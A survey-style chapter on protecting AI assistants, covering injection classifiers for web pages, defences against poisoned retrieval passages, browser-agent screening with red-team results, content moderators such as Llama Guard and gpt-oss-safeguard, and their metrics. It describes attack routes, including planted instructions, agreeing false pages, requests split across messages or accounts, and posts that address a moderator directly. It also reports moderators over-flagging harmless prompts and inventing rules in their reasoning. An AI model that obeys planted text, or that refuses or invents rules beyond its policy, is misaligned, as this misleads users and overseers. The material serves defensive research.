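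In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect injections in web pages. They started with about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read, and had three large models vote on which ones contained an injection; 5.3% did. After further checks, they paired each attacked page with a copy without the injection. Without these pairs, a classifier could learn to flag, say, shopping sites instead of injections.

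The resulting classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, flagged 1.35% of clean pages when given their HTML, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 98% of the attacks. GPT-6 Astra, given only a prompt, caught nearly as many attacks but flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of the attacks and flagged 4.0% of clean pages. The small classifier cost $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models.

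This comparison favours the small classifier somewhat, since it was trained on pages from the same collection. The collection also began with pages that an existing detector had picked out, so it probably contains few subtle injections that no detector noticed. Half the test pages contained an attack, but if only one page in 1,000 did, a classifier with these error rates would raise about 14 false alarms for every correct one.

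A separate classifier is useful even when the assistant can recognise an injection. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same pages twice, once to classify and once during a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the classification test.

### Comparing passages and measuring their influence

A false page may look normal on its own but disagree with other pages about the same subject. A *consistency check* compares the retrieved passages with each other, finds the largest group that agree and removes the rest. If eight passages date a clock tower to 1890 and two date it to 1910, the check removes the two. This may remove correct passages, for instance when one new page corrects an old mistake that the others repeat. An attacker may also evade the check by writing several false pages that agree with each other, or by copying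 the genuine ones closely and changing only the year.

Other methods examine how a passage affects the answer. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called *attention*, which controls how much that token contributes. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that adds up the attention on each passage and removes any with an abnormally large share. This could also remove the one genuine passage that contains the answer, because the model should give that passage a lot of attention too.

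Another method, TaskTracker, measures the influence of retrieved text by comparing a model's activations before and after the model processes the text. A large change of a particular kind suggests that the model has taken on a new task, as it would after processing an instruction.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use activations to look for false evidence. They don't need access to the assistant's own activations, because a smaller separate model reads the passages. The procedure for ten passages runs roughly as follows:

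1. The smaller model reads the question alone and produces a vector. It then reads the question with each passage in turn, and software subtracts the first vector from each result. The differences show how each passage changed the model's state.
2. Software subtracts the average of the ten differences from each one. This removes the part they share, which mostly reflects the topic, and leaves what is particular to each passage.
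3. It finds the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the ten resulting vectors. A few extreme vectors can drag an average a long way but have much less effect on this point.
4. It scores each passage by how far its vector points away from the median and from its nearest neighbours, and gives the assistant at most the five best passages.

Quan and colleagues prove that this filter removes every poisoned passage if fewer than half the passages are poisoned and the genuine ones cluster together, well apart from the poisoned ones. The proof does not show that false statements always separate like this. In their experiments, the filter worked well with one poisoned passage among ten, but with four or more the assistant gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. The filter discards half the passages even when all ten are genuine, which may explain why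 Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy without an attack fell by 7 to 15 percentage points on the three sets of questions.

### Answering from each passage separately

If an assistant reads ten passages together, one planted instruction can change the whole answer. RobustRAG, a defence that both surveys describe, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the ten answers. A malicious passage, whether it contains an instruction or a false fact, can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

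With a simple vote, it is easy to work out when this protects the right answer. Suppose that at most two of the ten passages about the clock tower are corrupted. Let *c* be the number of genuine passages that lead to the right year, 1890, and *w* the number that lead to the most common wrong year by honest mistake. The attacker's best move is to add both of his votes to that wrong year, so 1890 is certain to win if

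*c* > *w* + 2

| Genuine passages: 1890, 1910, no answer | Worst result after the attacker's two votes | Is 1890 certain to win? |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | 8 to 2 | Yes |
| 6, 2, 0 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 5, 3, 0 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 3, 0, 5 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 2, 0, 6 | 2 to 2 | No |

Six right answers from genuine passages are always enough, because only four votes are left. The developer can see the vote totals but not which passages are genuine. If one year leads by three votes or more, it also leads among the genuine passages, since removing two corrupted votes would still leave it ahead.

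The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most two of the ten passages, and voting cannot detect when that limit is exceeded. An attacker who controls six passages wins the vote. On the open web, this may take only a small share of the pages on a subject, because the attacker writes them to rank highly. The fake pages in the clickbait test took 92% of the top ten places, and PoisonedRAG adds five passages per question. The assumption is safer for a company's own document store, where the developer controls who can add files.

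Researchers measure such a defence by its *certified accuracy*, the share of questions it provably still answers correctly under any attack within the assumed limit. Xu and colleagues report 69–71% for RobustRAG on multiple-choice questions but only 31–38% on the same kind of questions without answer options. Free-form answers are harder to combine, and fewer passages contain enough information to answer the question on their own.

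Quan and colleagues tested several of these defences, including a consistency filter called CrAM, on the same two sets of questions, with one poisoned passage in ten and Mistral-7B writing the answers. The first set consists of ordinary factual questions, and many in the second require facts from more than one passage.

| Defence | Ordinary questions: accuracy without attack, attack success | Multi-passage questions: accuracy without attack, attack success | Seconds per ordinary question |
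|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71%, 40% | 73%, 60% | 0.49 |
| CrAM | 70%, 39% | 70%, 57% | 1.22 |
| RAGSentinel | 69%, 4% | 68%, 9% | 0.99 |
| RobustRAG | 64%, 11% | 57%, 30% | 3.15 |

Answering from each passage separately works badly for questions that need several passages. If one passage names the architect of a tower and another gives his birthplace, neither is enough to answer where the tower's architect was born. Most of the votes are blank or wrong, so a single poisoned passage can decide the result. The consistency filter barely helped in either set. The researchers compared their method with others on only 100 questions per set, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 4% and 39% is too large to be chance.

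### How browser agents screen pages

A *browser agent* is an assistant that can click, type and fill in forms as well as read. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, scans each page with classifiers, which the company calls probes, before the model acts on it. When a probe detects a likely injection, the software warns the model to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. Another classifier compares the model's next action with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

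In the tests for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), any alarm ends the run before the agent acts. This is stricter and safer than a warning, but every false alarm makes the task fail.

Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, who made ten attempts in each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

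| Model | Without safeguards | With probes and the action check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

These are the lowest published rates for any browser agent considered here, but the test used the probes and the action check together, so the page screen's share of the reduction is unknown. Probes helped less where Anthropic tested them alone. They reduced the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% on coding tasks, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% on tasks using a computer's graphical interface. An older set of probes had almost no effect in the browser, where attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without them and 16.7% with them. The action check therefore probably accounts for much of the fall to zero.

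Even with no successful attacks in 129 environments, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% of such environments. Earlier tests also looked reassuring. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic reduced the success rate of four browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to zero. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 and warned that no browser agent was immune. In the newer test, which uses stronger attacks, the rate for the same model was 16.7%.

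Other developers have published less comparable data. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 had one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors (links between the model and outside services). In a wider test that Anthropic ran with attacks from a public competition, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5. That test mainly compares the models' own resistance, because the Claude models ran without extra safeguards and the others may or may not have had some.

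### Limiting what a missed instruction can do

Attackers who adapt their text to the defence have defeated many published filters. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers therefore also limit what an agent can do, so that an instruction the filter misses does less harm.

Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act for the user, because an attacker can then make the model send the data out. Removing either ability blocks that route. For example, an agent that summarises web pages doesn't need access to the user's email, and one that sorts email may not need to send any. Companies that use Claude in Chrome can restrict it to approved websites, and users can choose to approve each action.

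Browsers stop one website's code from reading another site's data. *SPIDES* (2026) describes SOP-Guard, a more systematic approach that extends this rule to agents and asks the user before information crosses between sites in a way the rule forbids. A recipe page could still tell the agent to copy something from the user's bank account, but the agent would need the user's consent to carry it to another site. Clever wording doesn't get around the rule, because the rule applies whether or not the instruction is recognised. However, the protection relies on users reading what they approve, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

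An agent can still cause harm through actions that the rules allow. If a user asks it to book the cheapest hotel and a page lists a false price, the agent may book the wrong hotel without breaking any rule. Restrictions on actions also don't protect a user who asks when a clock tower was built and gets the wrong year, because the harm comes from the answer rather than from an action.

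## Llama Guard and other moderators trained on a fixed list of harms

Restricting an agent's actions doesn't help when the user asks for an answer that is itself harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer then needs a moderator that judges the user's request, the model's answer or both. Meta released Llama Guard for this purpose in December 2023, and many open moderators still follow its design.

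### From a list of harms to a score

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, wrote short descriptions of six categories of harm. They took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had a Llama model answer them, sometimes cooperating and sometimes refusing. Meta's red-teamers then labelled each message and answer as safe or unsafe and recorded its category. Three quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs went into training and the rest into testing.

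| Category | Messages | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 566 | 581 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |

The categories are very uneven in size. The training set would have had only about 67 unsafe messages on suicide and self-harm, compared with nearly 3,000 on criminal planning.

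The researchers then *fine-tuned* Llama 2, that is, they trained the existing model further on a particular task. They chose the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to keep the moderator cheap to run. Each training prompt had four parts: whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's, the list of categories with their descriptions, the conversation, and the required form of the verdict. The correct output was either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

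A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama 2. The developer can therefore stop after the first token and turn the two probabilities into a score:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("safe") + P("unsafe"))

Suppose the student's question about Equifax gets a probability of 0.30 for "unsafe" and 0.68 for "safe". The score is about 0.31, so the question passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.25. If the prompt lists only one category, the same calculation gives a score for that category alone.

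To make Llama Guard follow the list of harm categories in its prompt, Inan and colleagues removed categories from the training prompts at random. When they removed every category that a conversation violated, they also changed the conversation's label to "safe". A verdict of "safe" therefore means only that the conversation violates nothing on the list.

In principle, a developer can give Llama Guard a different list of harms, but this has a modest effect. The researchers tried it on OpenAI's moderation test set, which follows OpenAI's own categories. They measured performance by AUPRC, which combines *precision*, the share of flags that are right, and *recall*, the share of harmful items that the moderator catches, across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100. Llama Guard scored 83.7 with its own list, 84.7 with OpenAI's categories and 87.2 with two to four examples added for each category.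 Each moderator had an advantage on data labelled by its own maker's rules. OpenAI's moderation service scored 85.6 on OpenAI's set but only 76.4 on messages from Meta's test set, where Llama Guard scored 94.5.

Other developers rely less on a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes a moderator that takes a written policy as input at run time, and Anthropic generates the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers from a written constitution.

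### What later moderators added

The table shows the main additions since 2023, drawn largely from the overviews in *Opir* (2026), *TRACE* (2026) and *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026).

| Moderator | Year | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 2024 | A label for whether the answer is a refusal |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | A choice of sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters; images in a second version |
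| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 2024 | Checks that retrieved documents support the answer |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 2025 | Text and images in the main model |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | A middle grade, "controversial"; a version that judges each token |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | Explanations and custom categories |

Training sets have also grown. Llama Guard had 13,997 examples, WildGuard 86,759 and YuFeng-XGuard 2.8 million.

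WildGuard's refusal label lets a developer separate harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. It also helps the developer find harmless requests that the model refused needlessly.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" grade covers content whose harm depends on the context or on whose rules apply. The developer counts this content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, so a service for children and one for novelists can use the same moderator.

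A moderator that scores each token can stop an answer partway through. The base moderator in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for instance, flags an answer when one token scores at least 0.91 or three in a row score at least 0.86. But token-level moderators must classify each token without the rest of the sentence, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists as a limitation.

Some newer moderators write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which is slow. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a moderator to reason in its activations instead. It was 12.9 times as fast as a comparable moderator that writes out its reasoning, with similar results.

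### How F1 can hide a poor threshold

Researchers usually compare moderators by *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score reaches 100 only if the moderator flags every harmful item and nothing else. It does not count harmless items that the moderator correctly passes, and it depends heavily on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. For example, a program that flags everything scores 67 on a test set that is half harmful.

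Here are two invented moderators, tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless items and then used on 1,000,000 exchanges of which 100 are harmful.

| | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful test items caught | 450 | 400 |
| Harmless test items flagged | 50 | 2 |
| F1 on the test | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| Harmful exchanges caught in use | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms in use | about 100,000 | about 4,000 |

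Moderator A has the higher F1, but in use it raises about 96,000 more false alarms than B to catch ten more harmful exchanges. A may still be a good classifier with its threshold set too low, and raising the threshold might give much the same results as B, but F1 alone doesn't show this.

A developer choosing a threshold also needs a moderator with good *calibration*, which means that its verdicts are right about as often as its confidence scores suggest. To measure this, researchers group verdicts by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If 200 verdicts have a confidence of 90% and only 140 (70%) are right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

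### The LLaDA-Guard comparison

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested thirteen moderators on six public datasets of harmful and harmless items. They set the threshold at 0.5 for all of them. They also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. One of the thirteen was their own LLaDA-Guard, which works differently from Llama Guard. It hides words in the text and measures how well it can restore them if told that the text is safe, and again if told that the text is unsafe. Its score *s* is the difference:

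*s* = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe" explains the text better. The researchers hoped that having to account for the whole text would make the moderator less likely to react to one alarming word.

| Moderator | AUPRC | F1 | Harmless prompts that look harmful: share passed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 84.91 | 87.9% | 8.8 |
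| WildGuard | 92.7 | 84.83 | 77.0% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.1 | 82.75 | 80.2% | 13.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 78.05 | 94.8% | 9.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 75.80 | 93.2% | 12.7 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 71.8 | 35.65 | 98.0% | 16.1 |

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have nearly the same F1, but WildGuard flags 23% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12% for LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 3 flags only 5%, but its F1 is much lower. A developer of a general assistant, where nearly all requests are harmless, could reasonably prefer Llama Guard 3 to the moderators above it in the table. ShieldGemma flags even fewer harmless prompts, but mostly because it rarely gives anything a score above 0.5. On one dataset, its smallest version has an AUPRC of 90.9 but an F1 of only 26.2, so it ranks the items well but the threshold is too high.

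Lek and colleagues stress that LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated than the other moderators with a high F1. That is true, though Llama Guard 3 comes close. The good calibration also belongs to the benchmark. LLaDA-Guard converts its score into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If the true share of harmful texts is *h*, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of harm = *s* + log(*h* / (1 − *h*))

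The last term is zero when half the texts are harmful. When one text in 10,000 is harmful, the term is about −9.2, and a text to which the moderator assigns a 99.9% probability of harm has about a 9% chance of being harmful. A developer can make this correction if she knows roughly what share of the texts in her traffic are harmful.

The same researchers tested whether moderators judge the answer or the question. They paired each of 250 safe answers first with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe request, the share of answers flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate prompt templates for requests and answers. In a system that checks only answers, this error can block a good refusal.

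### Why rankings disagree

Llama Guard's measured improvement from its first version to its third depends on how one averages the scores. Across the five sets of prompts for which Sai and colleagues report F1, the average rises from 66.9 to 79.9 if each set counts equally, but only from 64.5 to 67.5 if each prompt does. Much of the larger rise comes from HarmBench, whose 239 prompts are all harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score perfectly on it.

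*RealGuard* (2026) also reports recall. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard judged requests with nearly the same accuracy (86.5% and 87.4%), but Llama Guard 3 caught only 63.4% of the harmful ones, while WildGuard caught 90.5%. Llama Guard 4 caught about the same share as Llama Guard 3, 63.6%. This fits the results of Lek and colleagues, in which the Llama Guard models raise few false alarms but miss a lot of harmful content.

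Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, found the reverse. Llama Guard 3 caught 96.1% of harmful requests but passed only 57.1% of harmless ones. Their questions differ from those in the other studies, but the table may also have its harmful and harmless columns swapped for the existing moderators. If so, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard catch 57%, 64% and 92% of harmful requests, close to the 63%, 64% and 90% in *RealGuard*.

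Their main proposal, which doesn't depend on these figures, is to have the moderator add a warning and a short explanation to the user's request instead of blocking it, and leave the main model to choose how to respond. This would spare the Equifax student a pointless refusal. It would presumably do less against a jailbreak, since the warning goes to the model that the jailbreak has already misled.

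*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tests 14 open moderators on 79,331 items from four datasets. The items cover eight kinds of content, including violence, harassment, self-harm and health misinformation. The paper treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missed harm is more dangerous than a false alarm. Ranking moderators by recall is risky because a moderator that flags everything has a recall of 100%, although prioritizing recall may be right for a single item about suicide.

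*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes other problems. Each moderator needs its own prompt format, so a low score may reflect a mistake in the test software. One NVIDIA moderator's training data may have overlapped with a test set. Speed is also hard to compare. In one run, a moderator with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 milliseconds and another with 0.6 billion took 37.2. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that the field has no common standard for these evaluations.

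Scores differ so much between tests that a lead of one or two points in F1 is almost no help in choosing a moderator. A developer would learn more by running two or three candidates on a sample of her own traffic.

### Specialised fields, other languages and images

A moderator can miss harm because it fails to recognize a word's specialized meaning. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset to allow for risk. Someone who asks for ways to hide large haircuts is asking for help misleading people about what assets are worth, but a general moderator may not flag the request.

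Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built ExpGuard, a moderator for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other language models sorted the prompts into 13 categories of harm, and the researchers kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. Experts in each field annotated a separate test set of 2,275 items. On that set, ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers.

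A bank or hospital would probably see a smaller gain, because the test prompts came from much the same process as the training prompts, and people who work in these fields may phrase things differently. Some of the labels are also debatable. One example marked harmful asks how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, a practice that Choi and colleagues say isn't always illegal.

*SafePro* (2026) tested whether models could recognise unsafe instructions given to agents that do professional work. Qwen3Guard recognised only 10.9% of them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard recognised 50.5%. General models did much better as judges. In *PolyGuard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the benchmarks, which often use improvised lists of harms and overlook risks specific to particular fields.

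Llama Guard was also fine-tuned only on English data, and Inan and colleagues did not guarantee its performance in other languages. *Opir* describes a later moderator, also called PolyGuard, that was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and beat other open moderators by an average of 5.5% on multilingual tests. This average can hide a poor result in one language, and it doesn't measure performance on dialects. The Qwen3Guard report warns that its moderator may flag some linguistic and cultural groups more than others, because its training labels reflect the assumptions of the people and datasets they came from, and that it may fail to account for regional laws and customs.

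Surface features also mislead moderators for images, sound and video. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired harmless pictures and clips with wording typical of jailbreaks. In another test, they replaced the content with blank images or silence. Moderators still flagged a substantial number of these harmless inputs. They also missed harmful requests whose meaning was clear only from the text and picture together.

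### A limit on moderators weaker than the model

More training data should narrow these gaps, but some of the difficulty may be permanent because a moderator is usually much smaller than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that follows from this difference in computing power.

Their main theorem begins with any program that writes a wide variety of harmless prompts. It says that there exist a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, with two properties:

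- The second program's prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

If such a filter flags 1% of harmless prompts, it will flag about 1% of harmful ones too. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the two rates stay about equal.

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a fixed, large amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many processors. Cryptographers have good candidates, but nobody has proved that any of them is secure.

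Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters with far more time, provided the model cooperates with the attacker. If the model and attacker share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the model instead has a public key, which the filter also knows, the proof needs public-key encryption. Both assumptions are weaker than time-lock puzzles, and much of internet security already depends on them.

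Another theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

These theorems all show that a troublesome model exists, not that Gemini or Claude is one, and Ball and colleagues call the models in their proofs contrived. They defend using them by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks. In 2016, a flaw of this kind in programs on the Ethereum network cost its victims more than $60 million.

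The theorems also have very little bearing on ordinary users. A small moderator may catch most harmful requests typed in plain words, since these aren't designed to be indistinguishable from harmless ones, but experiments are needed to measure how many it catches. The theorem about prompts also doesn't rule out catching the harm in the model's answer. Ball and colleagues accept that checking answers is trivial when the harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem on answers matters when the harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

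The limit applies to filters without full access to the model's internals. A probe on activations uses the results of the model's own computation, which the small filter doesn't have enough compute to repeat, so the theorem doesn't cover probes. This doesn't prove that probes work, but Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, which is an argument for looking inside it.

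A mild version of the gap already exists. An assistant fluent in dozens of languages may understand requests that a moderator trained mostly in English can't. A developer could close the gap with a moderator as capable as the assistant, at roughly twice the cost. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who trusted such a moderator might as well use it in place of the assistant.

### Harm spread over several requests

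A moderator that sees one message at a time can't detect a harmful request split across messages that are each harmless, however much computing power it has. For example, a user might ask how banks confirm a caller's identity, then how banks' letters are usually worded, then for a friendly telephone script. Honest people ask for each of these things, but together they could be preparation for a fraud.

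Showing a moderator the whole conversation may not be enough, because moderators trained on short texts do badly on long ones. Llama Guard's prompt has room for several turns, but Inan and colleagues built its training data from single exchanges. The clearest evidence comes from records of agents at work, where the harm may appear only over a series of steps. *StepGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 on complete records of 15.7 for Llama Guard 3 and 19.1 for Qwen3Guard, against 84.4 for GPT-5.4, a general model. On records from OpenAI's coding agent, *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) reports an F1 of 49.0 for Llama Guard 4, against 18.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 77.1 for a large general Qwen model.

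Much of this weakness seems to come from training. *BraveGuard* (2026) trained Qwen3Guard-8B further on complete agent records and tested it on a separate benchmark. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 86.4%, and the share of unsafe records it caught rose from 10.8% to 95.2%. The gain could be smaller for conversations in which a person deliberately splits up a request, because these differ from agent records.

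A user can also spread the questions over several conversations, and then only a review of the account can connect them. Such a review can flag many honest users, because people's questions follow their interests. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 honest users ask each of the three questions about banks, and ten fraudsters ask all three. If honest users' questions were independent, only about one honest user would ask all three, and ten of the eleven accounts under review would belong to fraudsters. But if 200 of the honest users train bank staff to recognise fraud, they may well ask all three too, and then only about one in twenty of the accounts under review would belong to fraudsters.

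Account review also fails if the user splits the questions among several accounts or several companies' assistants. In the second case, no single company has all the questions, however good its moderator is.

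## OpenAI's moderators that read a written policy

Editing the list of categories in Llama Guard's prompt has only a modest effect, because the model was trained on examples that reflect Meta's idea of harm. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderator that applies whatever rules the developer writes. It takes the rules and the content together, reasons about them in text and returns a label. Anyone can download it for free, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

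### From a policy to a label

People build an ordinary classifier by labeling thousands of examples according to a policy and training the classifier on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the policy itself. It infers the rules from what the flagged examples have in common, and changing the rules requires retraining it.

A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions. The content to judge goes in the user message and can be a question, an answer or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. The verdict may be a 0 or 1, the code of the broken rule, or a label with a short explanation. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

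OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and tells developers to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

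### A spoiler rule with one clause changed

Suppose a forum about a television series has this policy:

1. A post breaks the rule if it reveals a plot event from an episode released in the past 7 days.
2. A post with "spoiler" in its title is always allowed.
3. Return 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

The forum's software adds the episode's release date and today's date to each post, since the moderator has no other source for them. After complaints from members who watch late, the forum changes "7 days" to "14 days". The table shows the correct labels before and after the change.

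| Post | Episode released | 7-day rule | 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lighthouse keeper is Mara's father!" | 10 days ago | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with "spoiler" in the title | 10 days ago | 0 | 0 |
| "Mara sinks the ferry at the end." | 2 days ago | 1 | 1 |
| "Best episode of the year." | 2 days ago | 0 | 0 |

Only the first label changes, to 1, because the post reveals a plot event, the episode is less than 14 days old and the title carries no warning. The new rule applies from the next post. Before adopting it, the forum can run last month's posts through both versions to see how many more the new one would remove.

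A classifier trained on posts labelled under the old rule would keep applying that rule. The forum would have to relabel every post about an episode between 7 and 14 days old and retrain the classifier.

### Accuracy on several policies at once

OpenAI tested the moderator by giving it several policies in one prompt. An item counted as correct only if the moderator's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

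| Model | Items correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal moderator) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The last two rows show the general models from which OpenAI made the moderators, so the extra training produced clear gains of 13.8 points for the larger one and 11.5 for the smaller. The smaller moderator beat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's main model at the time, by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the test set.

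It doesn't give the number of policies either, which makes 46.3% hard to interpret. If there were ten and errors were independent, a moderator with about 93% accuracy on each policy would get this score. With five policies, 86% would be enough. The user guide says that adding policies to a prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy, so a developer with several rules may do better to check them in separate calls.

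On two public test sets, the models' scores were much closer. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 82.9, against 82.8 for the Safety Reasoner and 79.8 for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to an open-source chatbot, the larger version scored 79.3 and the smaller 79.9, slightly below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0. The larger version, which needs more expensive hardware, was no better than the smaller on either set.

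OpenAI's multilingual results come from MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam that professional translators put into 14 languages. The models answered it as chatbots, so the results don't measure moderation. At high reasoning effort, the larger moderator averaged 80.9%, compared with 81.3% for the model it came from, so the extra training barely lowered its score. But it scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. It will probably also apply a policy less well to posts in Yoruba than in Spanish, though these figures don't show how much less.

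### Wrong reasons and planted instructions

OpenAI warns that the chain of thought explaining a verdict can contain invented content, including rules that differ from those in the policy. In the spoiler example, the moderator might write that the forum bans spoilers for a month and then flag a post about a three-week-old episode. Someone who knows the policy would spot that mistake. A faulty explanation is harder to notice when the label is correct, and the same reasoning may give a wrong label on the next post. The forum would learn more by testing the moderator on posts it has already labelled than by reading a handful of explanations.

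The moderator may also follow instructions in the text it is judging. OpenAI ran a test in which the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger moderator resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the general model it came from. The smaller moderator resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its general model.

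OpenAI considers this less important for a moderator because ordinary users don't talk to it directly. That seems too relaxed, because the content to judge goes into the user's message, and people who want a post to pass have good reason to address the moderator in it. The test used a chatbot's task rather than classification, so the failure rate for posts could be quite different. A developer should measure it before relying on the labels.

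### The Safety Reasoner

The released models are an open version of the Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI developed for its own products. OpenAI trained the Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. This taught it to reach a verdict by applying the policy it is given, whereas ordinary training would have taught it to reproduce the verdicts of a single policy.

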